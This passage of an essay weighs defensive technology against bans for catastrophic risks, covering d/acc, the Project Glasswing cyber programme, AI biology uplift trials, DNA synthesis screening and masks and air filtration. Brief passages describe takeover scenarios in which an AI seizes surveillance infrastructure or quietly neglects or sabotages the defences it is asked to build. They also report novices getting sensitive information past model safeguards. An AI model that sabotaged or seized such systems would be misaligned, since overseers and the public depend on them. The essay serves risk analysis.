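In July 2025 Buterin applied the argument to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems with goals of their own take over the world. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) quotes his advice to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Buterin complained that people discussing the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could keep people safe. A powerful AI could take over such a system and use it to attack. A worldwide network of cameras and police robots would be far more useful to an AI seeking control than air filters in a million buildings.

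An enforcer would weaken part of this argument, because Buterin's main practical objection to slowing technology down is that whoever cheats gets ahead, and an enforcer would prevent that. Buterin would also support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, if legal liability were not enough to keep AI safe. But he regards this as a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. Any ban that depends on scarce equipment could weaken in the same way.

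Buterin also suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and causes a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. An enforcer could similarly require people to secure dangerous equipment instead of banning them from owning it.

### What defence cannot do

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agrees that protecting potential victims is better than hunting attackers when there is a choice, but often there isn't one. Societies catch murderers, for example, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. Kokotajlo would therefore decide case by case, which is roughly what anyone drafting a list of banned technologies has to do.

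In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Abram Demski raised a different problem. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the defences would have to come from the same AI systems that people needed protection from, and those systems could neglect important defences or build them badly. Tom Davidson replied that human experts could list the 50 most promising defensive projects themselves and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed a great idea, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on which omissions were suspicious.

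This is a serious objection to trusting AI, but it does not favour bans over defences, because an enforcer run by untrustworthy AI would be at least as dangerous as a vaccine designed by it. Drafters could reduce the risk by getting defences from several independent developers, though Demski warned that systems trained with similar methods on similar data may share faults.

Defences also tend to work against only one kind of attack. Buterin lists cyber-defence against an AI that hacks computers, biological defence against one that creates a plague and information defence against one that manipulates people. Secure computers do not protect anyone from a plague. If an attacker has three routes to the same goal, closing two may hardly reduce the risk, because the attacker can take the third. Demski thought that a superintelligent attacker would probably find a better method than any that people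 had prepared for. A list of banned technologies has the same weakness, since banning one weapon does not stop anyone from using another.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes d/acc from a security studies perspective. It argues that technologies have no built-in offense-defense balance, that their effects depend mostly on strategy and geopolitics, and that missile defence can make war more likely. This criticism matters most for Type-2a vulnerabilities, where states respond to each other's defences. It matters much less for defences against lone attackers, such as air filters, which don't threaten other states. The essay makes a partial exception for biotechnology and calls some defensive acceleration very promising.

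### Whether some weapons will always beat defence

A drafter should not propose banning a weapon solely because it costs far less than the defence against it, since the world may still be able to afford the defence. Some people argue, plausibly, that certain weapons will always be cheaper than any defence, and conclude that the only protection is to deny people the means to make them. But suppose a weapon costs $100,000 and protecting each of the world's 8 billion people costs $100 a year. The defence would cost $800 billion a year, or eight million times as much as the weapon. By the usual measure, that ratio overwhelmingly favours the attacker, but the world could afford the defence, which would cost less than the universal surveillance that Bostrom priced at about $140 a person.

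The relative cost of attack and defence matters more between states, whose budgets are closer in size, than between a state and an individual. Against individuals, the important question is whether any affordable defence would work at all. No building material at any price would let a city withstand a nuclear explosion at close range, so restricting access to the materials for a bomb protects people better than strengthening walls.

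*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains why a lead in AI might not solve this problem. While AI is improving, defenders with the best systems can hope to stay ahead of attackers with older ones. If performance in a field approaches a ceiling, that lead shrinks, and the outcome depends on whether the technology favours attack. Even before then, a lead may not be enough. For instance, an excellent protein-prediction model might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one.

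The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. That supports restrictions now, but today's balance is weak evidence of what mature defences could do. To justify a permanent ban, a drafter needs a reason to think the attacker's advantage would last, such as a physical limit on what protection can achieve.

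### Putting the defence in place first

Differential technological development is a middle position between banning dangerous technologies and letting everything advance at once. Bostrom has long promoted this approach, which speeds up protective technologies and slows down dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. It is sometimes hard to tell which technologies are protective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI built for defence can also speed up attacks, so funders have to judge whether a defensive project will make people safer overall.

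Defences take time to install, so it matters whether the weapon or the defence comes first. Suppose there are on average 0.025 successful attacks a year, one of the rates in the earlier table. If the defence takes ten years to install after the weapon becomes available, the chance of at least one successful attack in the meantime is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%, compared with about 5% if it takes two years. An enforcer that kept the weapon out of reach until the defence was in place could avoid most of this risk without a permanent ban.

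Many organizations never install the defences available to them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which examines cyber security at organizations that lag behind, points out that any result favouring the defender assumes that the defender invests. If only the attacker invests, the attacker has the advantage. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky also doubted that defences would arrive in time, noting that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast, pre-emptive defences.

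The speed of a defence once it is running also matters. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models layers of defence that an attacker must get through before the defender notices. In a simplified version with ten layers, each layer is a race between the attacker breaking through and the defender raising the alarm. If the two sides are equally fast, the attacker wins each race half the time and gets through all ten layers in about one attempt in 1,000. If the defender becomes twice as fast, the attacker wins each race a third of the time and gets through all ten in about one attempt in 59,000. Doubling the speed of detection would offset a 58-fold increase in attacks. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

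### Project Glasswing: a head start for defenders

Cyber security in 2026 offers some evidence on how well a head start works. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners that build and maintain essential software, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and did not release it to the public. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access". Anthropic explained in a May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that nobody, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It expected many other companies to develop similar models soon.

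How long a head start the defenders had depends on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure how well AI can exploit known flaws, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If competitors followed the trend, the defenders had roughly that long to prepare.

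Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also surged, because Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

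Fixing flaws soon became harder than finding them. By late May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Maintainers of open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

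The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws then tripled, from about 1,500 on 22 May to about 4,500 on 2 November, even though the share patched rose. By the first date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%, according to figures posted by Openwall (2026), a security site. By the second, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patched, or 12%, on its public dashboard. Some of the unpatched flaws may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check.

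Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, showed that maintainers had released patches for all 629 flaws, and that critics' lower count of 217 covers only those that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck made that count, which Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The critics' complaint about overloaded maintainers is more convincing. Curl's lead developer examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

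Outsiders cannot see most of what the partners repaired in their own products, so the public figures probably understate the benefit. This secrecy has also made the programme hard to judge. In June the security expert Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Cornelißen noted that by early November VulnCheck knew of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had used. That could mean the head start worked, or that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers.

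In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders repair every flaw they find. If they instead found every flaw but patched only 12%, an attacker who also found every flaw could still use the other 88%. In practice, defenders' head start in finding flaws seems to have helped most where the people who received the reports could fix the code themselves. Companies that used a public Claude model to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this largely to the companies not having to wait for volunteers to make the fixes.

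Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced in November that the company would shorten the time limit before it publishes the flaws it reports, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explained that AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. This overlap helps defenders who make repairs quickly, but it makes an attack more likely if they leave a known flaw open.

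### How far the lesson carries over to physical weapons

Software is one of the easier things to defend because a patch, once written, costs almost nothing to copy and can reach millions of machines in a day. Physical defences such as air filters must be manufactured, then installed and maintained in every building that needs them, so a lead of seven months would not be nearly enough. If volunteers cannot keep up with free patches, poor countries may have trouble keeping up with equipment they have to buy.

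Buterin thinks AI could close much of this gap. He argues that if the strongest AI can build factories across the countryside within a few years, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in the same time. Davidson thought that a six-month delay to the defenders' AI might not matter, because a physical takeover would also take years to prepare. This reasoning is sensible for attacks that need a lot of industry, but much less reassuring for weapons that a small group could make, particularly if they spread on their own.

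Physical attacks are also harder to recover from than cyberattacks. A company can often restore its data from backups and repair the flaw, but nobody can bring back the victims of a plague. Developers can rewrite code they cannot secure, whereas people have much less freedom to redesign the human body and cannot change the laws of physics. One advantage of physical defences is that a filter or mask can block many different germs before anyone has identified them, while a patch usually repairs only one flaw.

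An enforcer could give people much more time to build physical defences than Anthropic could give software developers, because a company can hold back its own model but not its competitors'. An enforcer could hold back a dangerous technology everywhere for a decade, or for however long it took to protect people.

### When defence is enough

Defence can take the place of a ban if it meets these conditions:

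- At a price the world will keep paying, it would reduce the harm from likely attacks to well below civilizational devastation.
- It would cover all the main ways of using the technology to attack, including variants nobody has designed yet, or its designers could update it faster than attackers could change their methods.
- People have installed it almost everywhere it is needed, including in poor countries and badly run organizations, before the weapon becomes widely available.
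- No single AI system or authority could switch it off or turn it against the people it protects.

If a defence would work but most of the world has not installed it, a temporary ban is enough. The ban should end when the defence reaches a stated level of coverage rather than on a fixed date, which might come too early. If no affordable defence would work, a permanent ban is the only option, though partial defences would still reduce deaths from the attacks it fails to stop. For example, if an enforcer stopped 90% of attacks and defences saved 90% of the people whom the remaining attacks would have killed, expected deaths would fall by 99%.

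## Engineered pathogens and who could make them

Of the technologies that might be banned, contagious engineered pathogens come closest to Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom". They are viruses or bacteria altered or built so that they spread from person to person and cause severe disease. The danger depends on how much harm one release could do, how many people could cause one, and how many of those people would want to.

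### Why biology differs from other weapons

Most weapons do damage roughly in proportion to how many someone builds, but a contagious pathogen multiplies on its own. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than a billion in 30 rounds of infection. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or stay at home. Even so, limiting how much material anyone may hold, which works well for plutonium, would achieve little against a contagious pathogen.

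The equipment is also in everyday, legitimate use at universities, hospitals and drug companies. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that this overlap makes harmful work hard to tell from useful research. A bomb-maker's main problem is getting the material, but in biology the main barrier has been expertise, which AI may be able to supply.

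It is less clear how bad an engineered pathogen could be. To reach Bostrom's threshold, it would have to kill about 1.2 billion people or wreck the world economy for a decade, despite everyone's efforts to avoid catching it. Chan and colleagues note that a new genetic sequence is not necessarily dangerous, because a pathogen needs several traits at once to cause harm on a large scale. AI has already designed working viruses that infect bacteria, but nobody has published an experimentally confirmed case of AI designing a new human pathogen.

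### Aum Shinrikyo: money without skill

The best-known evidence that expertise matters comes from Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult was rich and determined, but before turning to sarin it had failed to make biological weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, largely because its members could not tell harmful strains from harmless ones. The anthrax they grew was a strain used in vaccines. Their sarin was also too impure to kill on the scale they wanted.

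A competent adviser might have caught these mistakes, so Aum might have killed vastly more people with a modern AI system. But neither of the biological agents it tried spreads easily from person to person, so a success would have been a terrible local attack rather than a pandemic. The case shows that money was not enough for success in the early 1990s, but we can't tell from it how much of the missing skill an AI system could have provided.

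### What trials with novices have found

Researchers measure uplift, or how much an AI system raises a person's chance of succeeding at a dangerous task, by comparing people who have AI with people who do not. Early tests found little uplift. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. They also describe an exercise by the research organization RAND in which attack plans written with AI were no more viable than plans written without it. The models in both tests are now several generations old.

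*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Staff judged the results without knowing who was in which group.

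AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the data, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

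Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed, so they overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help. However, participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one, which are some of the hardest parts of a real project.

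Researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio later read the participants' conversations with the models. Their November 2026 paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), reported that the models had often given wrong advice, which may partly explain why AI helped so little. In one task, the original coding implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them (21%) could do the practical work. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used the right materials and a suitable method, so the practical success rate could have been as high as 41%. Nobody can tell whether the others would have failed even with the right materials and method. Models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect, but nobody has published one with current models.

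AI helps novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so people may gain more as they learn to use the models. About 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

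Zhang and colleagues could not hide from participants which group they were in, and some participants had worked on testing AI models before, but a fourfold difference is too large for these problems to explain. The results of the two trials are compatible if knowing what to do is only part of the difficulty. In terms of the formula N × m × s, AI has clearly increased the number of people who can plan such work, but no one has shown that it has much increased the number who can carry it out.

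The internet group's results may be more worrying to a drafter than the comparison between the groups, because one beginner in 15 completed the core tasks within eight weeks without any AI. Real attackers would face many more obstacles, but millions of people could get as far as these beginners did, so even a low success rate could make N large. A 1.4-fold increase in s, by contrast, would matter little beside the 40-fold uncertainty about m.

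Novices may also be the wrong people to test. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can recognize bad answers. Organized groups can pool their skills and equipment. Laboratory insiders already have access and can get around checks that would stop a stranger. States gain least in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter to a programme with specialists and secret data.

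### What AI companies say

In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). This is much weaker evidence than a test showing that a model does help. However, Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire such weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4.

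In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Ossoff (2026), a US senator writing to the White House science office, quoted the open letter's warning of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA manufacturers among the signatories too. The rules would apply to their industry and place little burden on the AI companies.

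The AI company Reflection tested whether its new model, Beam, would help novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model materially helps. The trial was small, one participant's result was far out of line with the rest, and nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. Such a trial could miss a substantial effect, so it is weak evidence for such a firm conclusion. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

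### Whether the danger is overstated

Many scientists are not convinced of the danger from engineered pathogens. They cite the practical skill required, the unpredictability of disease, the shortage of people who would want to make such a pathogen, and the physical limits on the worst outcomes. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in the magazine's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few consider present safeguards sufficient.

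Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot easily write it down. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a summary of recent evidence, lists several striking demonstrations of AI in biology but notes that none of them amounts to making a weapon from start to finish, which supports the sceptics on one point. The summary also cites interviews with 130 experts, about 76% of whom were concerned about misuse.

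Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is poor protection. Thousands of students learn such skills every year, and automation could make the skills less necessary. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. He stresses that people built and stocked the laboratory and repaired some of its failures, and that nobody has shown that a novice could use it for dangerous work. AutoDNA is therefore weak evidence about today's attackers, but an enforcer has to plan for laboratories decades from now.

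A pandemic would spread unpredictably and come back to harm whoever released it, which should deter anyone with something to lose. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, called this a strong argument about states but gave two reasons not to rely on it. A government might want a contagious weapon to retaliate after being attacked. Weapons programmes also develop bureaucratic interests of their own, and the Soviet Union spent heavily on smallpox whether or not that made strategic sense. The argument does not apply to the apocalyptic residual, who would not mind being harmed themselves.

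Few people seem to have a motive, judging by how few biological attacks there have been. However, MIT Technology Review reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that some users asked its models how to make dangerous pathogens. Many of them were presumably curious or testing the safeguards, so their requests are weak evidence about the size of m. The earlier arithmetic suggests that if the number of capable people grows large enough, someone will attack even if very few of them have a motive.

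Physical limits make human extinction from an engineered pathogen less likely. A pathogen that attacks people has only a few routes into the body, and people can block most of them. Crop diseases tend to spread slowly, and farmers grow many different crops. Even if all photosynthesis stopped tomorrow, the atmosphere would contain enough oxygen for over a thousand years. But a disease could devastate civilization without coming near any of these limits. It could kill 15% of the world's people, and many more could die when hospitals, food suppliers and power stations lost their workers.

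### Estimates of extinction risk

People have survived natural diseases for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk of one killing everybody must be extremely small. Nearly all the risk of extinction from disease comes from technology. There is no historical record from which to calculate that risk, so the available estimates are judgements.

Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival at 1–3% within our lifetimes. For comparison, he cites an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of about a 50% chance of another pandemic at least as bad as Covid-19 within 25 years. His own estimate covers every kind of biological catastrophe, and he discusses mirror bacteria and attacks by AI systems as well as human-made plagues, so the risk from contagious pathogens in human hands must be smaller.

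We can use the formula to work out how many people would have to be able to make an attempt for such an estimate to be right. If a lifetime means another 50 years, 2% is about 0.0004 catastrophes a year. If one attempt in ten succeeds, that requires 160,000 capable people at an m of one in 40 million, or 4,000 at an m of one in a million. Both numbers are believable for some point in the next 50 years, so the estimate is not unreasonably high. But nobody knows which value of m to use, and an estimate ten times higher or lower would be hard to refute.

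The people who write an enforcer's rules do not need to settle this, because a catastrophe that reaches Bostrom's threshold must be at least as likely as one that threatens everybody.

### What an enforcer could ban

A ban could target at least three activities: work on biological weapons, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and the sale of synthetic DNA without screening. Banning all of biology would be too broad, because it would deprive people of new medicines, vaccines and crops.

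The world would lose almost nothing by banning work on biological weapons, which a treaty already prohibits. But this work is hard to recognize, because legitimate disease research uses much of the same knowledge and equipment, and a programme can hide its purpose even from its own staff, as the Soviet one did. An enforcer that looked only for declared weapons would probably find none, so inspectors would need something else to watch.

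Research that deliberately makes a pathogen more contagious or more deadly is easier to define, since the definition depends on the result rather than the researcher's purpose. Some scientists do it openly, hoping to learn which natural diseases might become dangerous and to prepare vaccines. It also carries a risk of accidents, and any published result may help everyone with worse intentions at once. A ban would affect a small part of biology, though its limits would be hard to draw because researchers often cannot say in advance what an experiment will do.

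Synthetic DNA is the best chokepoint of the three. A genetic sequence designed on a computer can't do anything until it is made into a physical molecule, and most laboratories order the molecules from companies or make them on a benchtop machine. Screening means that the seller checks both the order and the customer. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, a page by the US standards agency NIST, calls synthesis technologies fundamental to American biotechnology, so banning them outright would be very expensive. Banning only unscreened sales would add a little paperwork for honest customers.

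Restricting AI tools for biology would be harder than restricting DNA orders, which still have to pass through a supplier or a machine. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those judged potentially dangerous were fully open source. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-source tool, and an enforcer could hardly collect them all.

### Where screening law stands at the end of 2026

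Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern behind it to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private organizations wrote screening software that companies could choose to use.

The United States made some screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the standards agency has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines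 must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The November policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Because it is an executive decision, a future president could revise it. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go further, but neither has passed. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a bill tracker, shows the House bill still in committee after its introduction on 31 August. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI is urging the sponsors to combine them and pass a law early in the next Congress.

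*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to Americans. That would spread the practice without a treaty, but only among companies that want American customers.

Campaigners' goals for 2030 fall well short of what an enforcer would need. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that by then more than 80% of suppliers will screen their orders and customers, and that 90% will identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Those would be great improvements, but an attacker needs only one careless supplier. A worldwide enforcer would therefore want to cover the remaining suppliers, as well as the older machines already in laboratories.

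Even perfect screening of DNA orders would not block every way to make a pathogen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations. Screening software has also often relied on resemblance to known hazards. Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design sequences with little resemblance to them, so the enforcer would have to keep updating the software.

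### A provisional place on the list

The case for banning contagious engineered pathogens is stronger than for almost any other technology, given the harm they could do and the number of people who could make them. One successful attempt could be enough to cause a catastrophe, the equipment is widely available, and AI is reducing the need for expertise, though trials do not yet show that it has removed the practical barrier. An enforcer should ban weapons work from the start, and unscreened DNA sales as soon as suppliers everywhere can comply. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous is better suited to a temporary ban, because it has some medical value and the danger depends on how well people can protect themselves.

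How long these bans would have to last depends on whether defences can stop transmission. If defences kept each infected person from infecting, on average, as many as one other, an outbreak would die out, and national authorities could handle a release as a serious crime. An enforcer could then lift the ban on research and perhaps leave screening to national law. If attackers could always design a pathogen that evaded the defences, the restrictions would have to be permanent, and screening alone would probably not be enough to enforce them.

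## Defences that work against any pathogen

A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, so a country that relies on vaccines has to guess what an attacker will release. Masks, air filters and germ-killing lamps block or destroy nearly any airborne pathogen, including ones that nobody has designed yet. If enough people had these defences, an enforcer could perhaps lift some of its bans on biology.

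### A world immune to biological catastrophe

In 2020 Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, described a society in which pandemics could hardly start. Machines would constantly sequence the genetic material in sewage, hospital samples and water from air-conditioning units. This would reveal a new organism soon after it began to spread, and officials would isolate the people who carried it. Sealed buildings, filters and sterilization would protect everyone else, while robots did the jobs that people could not safely do in person.

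Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, results from the Italian town of Vò suggested that mass testing can help stop an outbreak. The town tested everybody and found 3% infected. Ten days later the share was 0.3%, and then it fell to zero. But Vò has only about 3,000 people, and a small town is much easier to isolate than a city.

Shulman modelled the barriers on laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, where accidents happen about once in several hundred worker-years. Such laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot to build, roughly the price of a home in San Francisco. He guessed that some rich countries could protect their people to that standard with existing technology, given years of warning and an effort on the scale of the Second World War, but they would not do it for a speculative threat. He thought such protection would become realistic if AI and robotics made societies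 vastly richer. He also expected many countries to have enough sequencing capacity by 2050.

If Shulman is right, bans on pathogens need not be permanent. If the risk stayed at 0.05% a year, a catastrophe would happen every 2,000 years on average, so a ban would have to last as long as civilization. But if defences can bring the risk close to zero, the ban only has to cover the decades before they are ready.

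These defences are also hard to misuse. Researchers who prepare a separate medicine for every possible attack have to work out what those attacks would be, which could help an attacker, whereas an attacker could learn almost nothing from air filters. Shulman did see a drawback, because better protection against laboratory accidents might make governments less afraid to run weapons programmes.

### Respirators

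Snyder-Beattie's *The Four Pillars*, a 2025 essay, proposes a cheaper plan that could start at once. Its pillars are protective equipment, hardened indoor spaces, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures. The first three are meant to keep people alive and essential services running until scientists find a vaccine or drug. Snyder-Beattie thought those three might be achievable by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

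Snyder-Beattie starts with the lungs because they are the easiest way for a pathogen to enter the body. Rich countries have largely stopped diseases that spread through water, but respiratory diseases still cause pandemics there. He prefers the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters, which lets through about 1% of particles. Some models also filter the breath going out. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one of these, the amount of infectious material that passes between them falls by a factor of 10,000 (100 × 100). He told 80,000 Hours that this should stop even measles, because there is a limit to how much infectious material a person can breathe out.

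The masks cost about $50 each, and he is fairly confident that manufacturers could cut the price to $10. At that price, 30 million masks for the Americans who keep power, water and hospitals running would cost $300 million, and a mask for everyone on Earth would cost about $80 billion. Tests suggest that the masks last 20 years in storage, so the yearly cost would be about 50 cents a person.

There is better evidence that the masks filter well than that they are practical for daily use. At the time of the interview, Snyder-Beattie had never worn one for a full working week, and he wanted tests of how well they fit after eight or ten hours. Beards spoil the seal, condensation builds up inside, and health workers dislike masks that make it hard to talk. The factor of 10,000 applies only while people are wearing the masks. If a tenth of transmission happens when they take them off, such as during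 meals, even perfect masks can't cut total transmission more than tenfold.

Few governments seem to have bought elastomeric respirators in bulk. In 2025 Snyder-Beattie knew of only one large order, from the US Department of Defense.

### Clean indoor air

People have to take their masks off somewhere to eat and sleep, so the second pillar is indoor air that is safe to breathe. The simplest method is to blow air into a building through a good filter. The extra pressure pushes air out through the cracks, which keeps unfiltered air from leaking in. Breeders already use filtered air and careful hygiene to keep alive laboratory mice that have no immune systems, and these mice cost only about ten times as much as ordinary ones. About 60% of American houses have furnace fans strong enough to push air through a hospital-grade filter.

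Far-UVC lamps are another option. They emit ultraviolet light of such a short wavelength that it damages microbes but hardly penetrates human skin, so they can run while people are in the room. Snyder-Beattie wants more studies and wider use, but doubts anyone could install the lamps everywhere within two years.

In an emergency, people might use glycol vapour, which comes from the same chemicals as theatrical fog. Studies in military barracks in the 1940s found that it cut the germs in the air by a factor of about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie expects a factor of more like 30 in a real building, because fresh air keeps carrying the vapour away. American factories already make enough glycol to treat all the country's industrial floor space and some of its homes. Snyder-Beattie considers the vapour very safe but wants more research on long exposure.

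All this is much less developed than the masks. Snyder-Beattie estimated that $5–10 million a year would pay for a tested guidebook on protecting a building with materials at hand, but in 2025 he could not name anyone working on it full time. Finland and Switzerland have room for all their citizens in shelters that keep out biological agents, but those citizens are about 0.2% of the world's population.

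### Detecting an unknown disease

Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients turn up with strange symptoms. That worked fairly well for Covid-19, which scientists sequenced within two weeks of the first cluster of cases in Wuhan. It failed for HIV, which causes severe symptoms only eight to ten years after infection and spread for decades before anyone noticed. An airborne disease with a similar delay could infect most of the world before the first deaths.

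Metagenomic sequencing might detect such a disease. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample, rather than testing for particular germs, and looks for anything new or suddenly more common. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American project, does this with sewage from more than 20 places. In one Missouri city it found that influenza C, which doctors rarely test for, was about as common as influenza A.

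Detection is still slow. Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of 2025 the project could detect a new virus before it had infected 1% of a population, which he called "not very good". His target is about 0.1%. If infections double every three days, an alarm at 1% comes about 17 days before half the population has caught the disease, and an alarm at 0.1% comes about 27 days before. Gaining those ten days takes about ten times as much sequencing, because the disease is a tenth as prevalent. For a stealthy disease that doubled only once a month, the same increase in sequencing would gain more than three months.

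Snyder-Beattie put the cost of a robust early system at under $100 million a year, but he does not expect it to contain a fast outbreak. The laboratories filter out most bacteria to make viruses easier to see, so they could miss a dangerous bacterium that resembled a common one. An attacker might also use AI to disguise a virus. Snyder-Beattie argues, plausibly, that checking whether a sequence is dangerous should be easier than designing it, but defenders would still have to build the checking software.

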